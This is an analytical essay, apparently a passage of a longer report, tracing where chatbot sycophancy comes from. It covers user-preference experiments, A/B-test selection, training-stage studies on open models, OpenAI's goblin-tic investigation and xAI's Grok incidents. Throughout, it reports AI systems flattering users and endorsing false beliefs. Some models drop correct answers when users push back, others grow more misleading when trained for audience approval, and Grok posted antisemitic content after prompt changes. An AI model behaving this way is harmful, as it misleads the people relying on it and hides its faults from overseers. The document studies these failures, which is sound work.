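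The strongest evidence that people prefer flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of the user's behaviour.

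Participants rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher (0.61 points on a seven-point scale).

In the live chat, flattery made people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

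The critical chatbot used for comparison was harsh, though. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that it had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked being condemned for eight turns, and a tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might have scored just as well. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they came back.

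Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier over more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. It flagged those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that someone was persecuting them. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

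But a lab doesn't have to pass its users' tastes on to its model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out the same problems, and the rate of bad replies barely changed. The reward model didn't favour bad replies as users' clicks had, but it didn't correct the problem either. How far the clicks shape the model depends on how people at the lab choose to use them.

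### Choosing the winner of an A/B test

Shapira and colleagues also analyse what happens when a model writes N replies and keeps only the one with the highest reward. Any trait that is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies becomes more common, and the effect tends to grow with N. The same algebra applies when a lab draws N candidate models from a pool and releases the one with the best A/B result.

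Suppose the candidates differ by accident in how much they flatter, and the correlation between flattery and the A/B score is 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, the winner among five candidates will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. With twenty candidates, the average difference rises to 0.93. Testing more candidates, which is normally considered diligent, therefore makes the problem worse. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next update, the increases can add up over several releases, although no single release looks very different from the last.

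Noise in real A/B scores weakens this effect. But as with HH, a test that counts the signal used in training adds little independent evidence, and judging by Meta's figures, the two can agree closely. Han and colleagues found that the average score their heart model gave to each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version later got from users. They recommend using the score as a check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, and warn that on its own it would mostly measure a positive tone.

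The heart model therefore predicts the A/B result very well but is a poor independent check. If different teams report the training score, the heart model's forecast and the A/B result, the person who approves the release may mistake them for three separate pieces of evidence.

Selection by an audience can increase faults other than flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions the majority preferred. They used two training methods and compared each trained model with its untrained version. According to an automated grader, misleading or harmful content was more common after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

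In the most striking case, a model's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against posts by the untrained version, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But popularity and dishonesty didn't always rise together. The other model's posts also became more popular, yet the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. One model's sales pitches became more misleading but sold almost no better than before.

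Because the audience was artificial, El and Zou also showed some of the sales pitches to people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, at least for that model and task.

### What a short test of averages misses

OpenAI said its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. Adding a signal for flattery would help, but a short test that reports averages would still miss some effects.

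Users can mark a reply down only after they notice that something is wrong with it, and the harm may come after the test is over. A man whose chatbot praises his plan to quit his job may be delighted that day and learn only months later that the plan was bad. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in Claude's ratings. The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations where users had acted on the model's advice and come to regret it, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

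An average can also hide harm to a small group. In a wider sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. Suppose a new model harms one user in a thousand, and all of those users switch from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. The approval rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. If the new model also pleases everyone else slightly more, the overall rate still rises. At that rate of harm, a product with hundreds of millions of users would harm hundreds of thousands of people.

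Usage metrics can also record dependence as satisfaction. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the effect described in its title. A daily return rate doesn't distinguish between someone who comes back because talking to friends has become harder and someone who comes back because the chatbot is good at fixing spreadsheets.

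### Whether users should get what they prefer

A company might reply that its job is to please its users. Han and colleagues make a reasonable case for this. The older method relies on paid raters who follow guidelines written by researchers, and neither group may want what ordinary users want. A lab that overrules its users substitutes its own taste for theirs. Some people want encouragement, recognize it as such, and are better off for having it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings they found could partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

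People often don't know that they are choosing flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the critical chatbot. Someone who wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one hasn't got what she wanted, even if she clicks thumbs-up. Her click is evidence of how the reply felt, and the lab still has to work out what it means. OpenAI accepted this after the rollback, when it wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

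A lab can also ask the same users later, perhaps after a month, whether the advice worked, whether they regret following it and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. Users are still the judges, but they have more information. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having the assistant check in with users from time to time. Longer studies are possible, since OpenAI has already worked with the researchers behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* on a month-long experiment in which people talked to an AI every day.

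Retention is a tempting reward signal because companies already measure it. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies. Even perfect predictions of who returns would not solve the problem of dependence, since some users may return because they depend on the chatbot.

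Follow-up surveys are better but slow, and many people won't answer them. A lab that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't wait months for each result, so it will probably keep using clicks and needs some way to stop them from selecting for flattery. Han and colleagues suggest maximising heart reactions only among replies that already score well for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim, by just enough to keep such agreement from rising above its starting rate. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

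The choice of baseline also matters. In the first worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. In the dilution example, the penalty would be zero because 26% is still below the starting rate. The lab would have followed the rule and still released a model that agrees with false claims almost twice as often as the one it replaced. Someone has to compare the candidate with the previous release to catch this.

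## Which stage of training the flattery comes from

Scores and clicks amplify habits that a model already has, so an investigator also needs to know how much the model flattered users before anyone scored its replies. Flattery learned from preference data suggests that the users and raters who picked flattering answers are responsible, while flattery learned from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) suggests that the developer's own staff are, because they chose the examples that the model imitates. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and add that developers tend to gain from the extra use that flattery brings, while users bear most of the risk.

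This contrast is slightly oversimplified. A developer also chooses the raters, instructs them and decides how much weight to give their choices. And many SFT examples come from other models that were themselves trained on people's preferences. Still, an investigator who knows the stage knows which team's records to check first.

Researchers have disagreed for years about which stage of training sycophancy comes from, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions the user had stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

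*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in Anthropic's data. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Preference data became the standard explanation for flattery, but Yang and colleagues complain that later papers mostly repeated this explanation without testing earlier stages of training.

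### Scores after each stage

Such a test needs checkpoints saved between the stages, which few developers release. Yang and colleagues found three families of open models with these checkpoints: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. All are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

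After SFT, each family goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant. This method uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to write the chosen one and less likely to write the rejected one, without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then get a round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every checkpoint:

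- **Rebuttals.** The model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, then meets objections that range from a bare denial to an invented citation. The score is the share of trials in which a correct answer becomes a wrong one.
- **Opinions.** A user describes himself and his views on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model picks one of two positions. A score of 50% is neutral.
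- **Advice.** The model responds to personal problems and doubtful assumptions. The score rises when it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
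| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

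The 92% figure understates that role in some cases because it counts from zero rather than from the base model's score. The lowest ratio was Tülu 3's on the opinion test, where the score rose from 72.1% in the base model to 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after preference training. Preference training therefore accounted for more than a third of that rise. On the same test, OLMo 3's largest jump came in the final round, when a program checked its answers and nobody expressed a preference.

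A high score after SFT also doesn't show that SFT caused it. On the rebuttal test, all three families scored lower after SFT than before it. But the base scores are hard to trust, because in half the trials the base models received the exchange as plain text ending in "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests the answer should change. SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint between the base model and SFT, which yielded to the rebuttal only 24.5% of the time. SFT then more than doubled that rate, an increase that a comparison with the base model alone would have missed.

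The clearest evidence that the flattery comes from SFT is the advice test, where every model family's score rose by at least 27 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. But a model that learns to act as an assistant will also learn to sound sympathetic, and this test counts validating someone's feelings as sycophancy even when the advice is sound. Some of the rise is probably ordinary politeness, which Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy would exclude.

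### Looking for flattery in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which datasets were responsible. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took 450 prompts from the opinion test and ran the model on each one twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the answer that doesn't. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a "sycophancy direction", v. They could then score any training example x by how far it lies along that direction:

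s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

Here a(x) is the example's average activation, μ is the average over all the training data they scored, and v has length one. A positive score means the example lies further towards the sycophantic side than typical training data.

To check whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the models answered 20 prompts about misguided beliefs and plans. An automated judge scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for OLMo 3.

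SFT data and preference data had similar average scores, with neither consistently higher. But the models were trained on far more SFT examples than preference examples, from 7 times as many in Tülu 3 to 43 times as many in SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets.

This is not strong evidence, because the high-scoring datasets are not full of flattery. Typical examples include a school maths problem in which a sceptical farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and another about the cost of taking three children to a swimming pool. SmolLM3's top dataset contains summaries of messages, such as one in which Michael is pleased with a project's progress. Yang and colleagues notice that the high-scoring data tends to include named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun". The direction may partly measure cheerfulness, which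 accompanies flattery in the test prompts but is harmless in a maths problem.

They acknowledge that the scores suggest causes but don't establish them. To show that a dataset made the model sycophantic, somebody would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour changed.

Comparing averages is also biased against SFT. In SFT the model imitates whole examples, so their general style matters, whereas in DPO it learns from the difference between two answers, so a dataset with an ordinary average can still push hard in one direction. Yang and colleagues report that the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The differences were small, but the preference data were pushing the models towards sycophancy.

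### Preference training without anyone's preferences

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did retrain models, and their results suggest again that preference training may be a source of the flattery. They challenged their models' correct answers to 1,000 factual questions, each in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook contradicts it. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training.

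Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to how the developers had produced the pairs of answers. For nearly half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, a fairly large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The developers meant OLMo 3 to learn from the difference in quality. But the larger model also gives way when challenged 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo 3 learned that too. The rate reached 35% when the researchers trained on these pairs alone, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

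Nobody reading the preference data would have noticed that it encouraged flattery. Hardly any of the examples involve a user disputing a fact, and an automated judge rated the chosen answers as agreeing with the user no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the flattery, because the tendency was spread thinly across the whole dataset. Ordinary SFT on the same chosen answers produced less than half of the increase in flattery, so the contrast with the rejected answers also contributed.

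In this case, identifying the training stage does not settle who is to blame. The flattery came from preference training, but no user or rater had preferred it. Someone on the development team picked two models for a sensible reason, and training also passed on an unwanted difference between them. That person is causally responsible but hard to blame, at least for a choice made before Blank and colleagues' findings became known. A developer who now uses the same method without testing for the effect has a weaker excuse.

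Tülu 3's developers used a varied pool of models to generate answers for its preference data and had GPT choose the better ones. In Blank and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly during preference training. When they rebuilt the preference data with the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues had tested the same step in OLMo 3's training and found a rise of only 3.3 points. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two studies used different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues' objections included invented evidence, and the SFT checkpoint already gave way to them 60.5% of the time. Most of Blank and colleagues' challenges offered no argument, and the SFT checkpoint usually resisted them. A lab that used only Yang and colleagues' harsher test could have concluded that this stage was nearly harmless.

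### Deferring to a claim and giving way to a challenge

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from using one name for two behaviours. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt when it first answers, or it may answer correctly and then abandon that answer when the user objects. They measured both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), using multiple-choice questions so they could read the probability of each option directly.

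They also distinguish between how far a user's suggestion moves the model and whether the model's answer changes. A model's firmness is the lead its own answer has over the option the user will suggest, measured as the difference between their log probabilities. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The answer flips if the suggested option becomes the most probable one, which can happen only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

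For example, suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. Its firmness is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The user says "I think the answer is B", with a push of 1.5, which exceeds the firmness, so the model flips. A later checkpoint gives the same two options 95% and 1%, so its firmness is about 4.6. It keeps its answer even if the user's remark now has a push of 3. Someone counting flips would call the later checkpoint more independent, although the user's opinion moved it twice as far.

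Yao and colleagues found much the same in real models. Post-training (SFT and everything after it) made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy mostly improved by only a few points. The later checkpoints therefore flipped less often, though they were no harder to push. The larger lead also makes their mistakes harder to correct, because a user with a valid correction has to overcome it too.

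Every base model already showed deference, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and more to a confident user than to a hesitant one. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendants on four datasets, and the order was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training made some models much more deferential, widening the gap between the strongest and weakest suggestions several-fold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. It becomes sycophantic when it outweighs better evidence that the model already has.

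The results were quite different when Yao and colleagues challenged models' correct answers by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its correct answers more often than its base model did, even on questions where the two were equally firm. The released models still dropped between 6% and 52% of their correct answers on the one-fifth of questions where they were firmest.

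The post-trained models gave way even more when the user named another option. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of their correct answers when it came before the question, but 61–100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would resist more when it was surer. Qwen2.5's released version came closest to that pattern, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

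The behaviour was already present after SFT in both lineages that have an SFT checkpoint. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. So SFT can teach a model to give in to users, and whether preference training then weakens or strengthens that tendency depends on the training recipe.

The base models may be less steady than they appear. Yao and colleagues excluded OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, and the other base models had little training in holding a conversation. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports a different result from 741 checkpoints across 30 lineages. In most lineages, models gave way before post-training began, and post-training moved the average up or down, typically by about 11 percentage points.

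The findings may conflict partly because the methods differed. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the model had chosen. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it, usually a verdict on a moral dilemma, so the model was sometimes defending an answer it would not have given. Huang and Cai subtracted the rate at which models changed the verdict without any pressure, but models may still give up an assigned answer more easily under pressure than one they chose.

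A base model may also no longer be a model of raw text. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion initially raised the rate of answer flips by 24 percentage points, but this effect grew to 59 points soon after the developers began mixing instruction-style examples into the later part of pretraining. An investigator who blames "pretraining" for this growth would be blaming another team's choice of data rather than text from the internet.

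### Raters, automated judges and user profiles

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) look at people's choices directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. Their automated grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

They first checked three public collections of human preferences to see whether the preferred answer in each pair was more or less agreeable than the other. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices by paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

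Many of the preferred answers agreed with users who were right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that people simply reward flattery. But when Chatbot Arena's users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer, which the averages hide. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. Someone choosing an answer for herself may want support, whereas an annotator in a study of people's values may be thinking about what a good answer would be. The team that decides whom to ask, and how, therefore shares responsibility for the resulting preferences.

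These are gaps in the labels, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on those labels, so the effect on a trained model could be larger or smaller.

A second experiment did involve training. Many labs now use a language model as the judge in reinforcement learning and give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward. The researchers chose 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude Opus to write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics were flawed, including the one for social harmony, which rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

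They trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and another with a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so only about two points of the gap came from promoting the value. The gap was still growing when training stopped, and it reached 6 points for supportiveness. But when the researchers picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

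In the last experiment, which involved no training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models, including GPT-4o, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the question. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect didn't come just from extra text in the prompt. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

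These numbers can't be used to rank the three causes, because the figures for preference data compare pairs of answers, while the others measure changes in a model's behavior. Those two aren't directly comparable either, because one comes from a short training run on a small model and the other from adding a paragraph to the prompts of much larger models. The profiles were also synthetic, and a real memory feature may supply less complete information. But the prompt result means that a product team can increase sycophancy without changing the model, and an investigation that looks only at training would miss that cause.

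### Whether preference training still amplifies flattery

These findings are more compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* might suggest. The theory predicts that preference training will increase sycophancy with some rewards and reduce it with others, which fits the mixed results for OLMo and Tülu well. A model that already agrees 90% of the time also has little room to become more sycophantic.

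Yang and colleagues' findings are hard to apply to a company like OpenAI mainly because of the preference data they studied. In all three families, language models wrote and ranked most or all of the answer pairs. The findings are therefore good evidence that models can become sycophantic without much influence from human preferences, but they can't rule out human preferences as a cause, because the study barely tested them. Thumbs-up clicks from millions of users could have a quite different effect, and Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that giving such reactions even a small weight can change a chatbot's manner.

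The studies are also limited by model size, since most of their checkpoints have no more than 8 billion parameters. Huang and Cai included some larger ones, but no outside researcher has the intermediate checkpoints of a leading commercial model. Huang and Cai's work also suggests that one model is a poor substitute for another. They listed the questions on which the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gave way most, then tried to predict the list from other checkpoints. They predicted 90% of the list correctly from the model's own preference-training checkpoint, but only 50% from a different model built on the same base.

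### What this means for GPT-4o

None of this rules out user feedback as a cause of the increase in flattery in April 2025. OpenAI's teams were trying to explain why HH flattered people more than the previous version did, while Yang and colleagues were asking how much of a released model's total sycophancy was already present at an earlier stage. Even if nine-tenths of GPT-4o's flattery had come from its base model and SFT, the new reward signal could still have caused the entire increase that users noticed that week.

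The findings matter more for the flattery that remained after the rollback. Users' choices are an obvious possible cause, because GG, the version OpenAI restored, had also trained on them. But the open models became sycophantic without such training, so GPT-4o's SFT examples or base model may have contributed just as much. If so, removing every click from its training would have left much of the flattery, and the people who curated its examples would share causal responsibility with those who introduced LUPO. OpenAI has not published the data or checkpoints that would settle this.

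Memory looks somewhat more likely to have contributed than it did from OpenAI's statements alone, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user increased sycophancy in all 14 models. They did not test HH or ChatGPT's memory feature, so their results don't show how much the April changes to memory contributed. OpenAI could find out by running HH on the same prompts with users' memories switched on and off, which would require no retraining.

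## Other faults that labs have traced and published

OpenAI has published no such experiment on GPT-4o, but a year after the rollback it described in detail how it had traced a much sillier habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit did little harm, but nobody at the company had wanted it, and it came from an ordinary training decision, as flattery can.

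### How OpenAI found the source of the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, perhaps because both words were still rare.

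A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and this time found a link to Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's personality settings. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses in the other settings.

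Because the habit seemed to grow from one model to the next, the staff suspected that training was amplifying it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

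The third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy setting still had to be explained. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was following the Nerdy prompt, so staff tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use made-up numbers, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate without it also roughly doubled, from 0.05% to 0.1%.

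Finally, the staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing the two words. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI combines these clues into a feedback loop:

1. A reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses happen to mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
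4. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from these examples mentions goblins even more readily.

The fourth step does the most to spread the habit. A reward signal affects the model only while developers are using it, but an example can stay in a dataset and reach later models whose developers have never heard of the reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins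 Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI put on the code-sharing site GitHub a few days before the company explained it.

A fuller investigation in November might have kept the fault out of GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say when that model's training began, so it is hard to tell how much the delay mattered.

### Which clues show a cause

Most of these clues are correlations. The 175% rise shows only that the word became more common after GPT-5.1 came out, and any other change in that model could equally have caused it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

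Goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy setting, which narrows the search for a cause but doesn't show that the reward was responsible. A prompt for playful language may produce goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Retiring the personality was a rough experiment, and OpenAI credits it with the drop in mentions that followed in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The drop shows that the setting was eliciting the mentions, but it doesn't show how the model acquired the habit.

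Comparing responses to the same task gives better evidence, because it rules out differences in subject. It doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score, since a response that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. The staff could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again. But this hardly matters for explaining the effect of training, because Shapira and colleagues proved that a behaviour that goes with high reward can become more common even if the reward was meant for something else.

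The comparison is therefore good evidence that the Nerdy reward pushed the model towards mentioning goblins. It doesn't show how far, because OpenAI reports the share of datasets in which creature responses scored higher, but not how much higher they scored.

The parallel growth fits OpenAI's view that the habit spread from Nerdy training to everything else, but it would also fit a second reward that favoured goblins with or without the Nerdy prompt. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. The SFT data did contain goblin examples for GPT-5.5 to imitate, but we can't tell from them how often it would have mentioned goblins without those examples.

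OpenAI's fix will provide some of the missing evidence if later models, trained without the reward and the examples, stop talking about goblins. But OpenAI removed both at once, so even a complete success wouldn't show how much each had contributed. The company doesn't need to know that to fix the model, but it matters for dividing causal responsibility, because different people may have designed the reward and chosen to reuse the model's responses as training examples.

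### Why a word is easier to trace than flattery

Anyone who searches old conversations, training responses and datasets for "goblin" will get almost exactly the same count. Flattery is harder to measure because no such word marks it. "Great question" is easy to count, but a person or another model has to judge whether the praise or agreement in each response was warranted.

An automated grader's mistakes can hide a real change. Suppose 2% of responses are sycophantic before an update and 3% afterwards, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. The share it flags would rise from 6.7% to about 7.6%, so a 50% increase in sycophancy would look like an increase of only 13%. A team that expects some variation from week to week could easily dismiss it.

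Searching the training data for flattery may not help either, since Blank and colleagues showed with OLMo 3 that data can teach flattery without visibly containing much of it. OpenAI could filter out the goblin examples because they contained the word. A filter for flattery would also have to keep justified praise, which is much harder than keeping legitimate mentions of frogs.

### Two explanations from xAI

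Other published faults had simpler causes. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its code review, and promised new checks on employees (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

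xAI's explanation of the cause is fairly convincing, because an instruction about one political topic would explain why Grok suddenly kept raising it. xAI explained much less about who was responsible. It did not name the person or explain the motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that it also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. An "unauthorized" change could have come from a junior employee who found a gap in the controls or from a senior one whom nobody dared to refuse, and these cases would call for very different remedies.

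The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. The person who made the May edit may still deserve most of the blame, but whoever was in charge of the review process already had a warning that someone could bypass it.

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which added outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and identified three harmful lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third was an instruction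 to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

Two of these lines would have encouraged a form of sycophancy. xAI says that Grok reinforced any leanings users had shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The instruction about tone resembles the one to "match the user's vibe" that OpenAI removed from GPT-4o's prompt. Matching a user's tone may do little harm when the user is cheerful, but it is more harmful when the user is praising Hitler.

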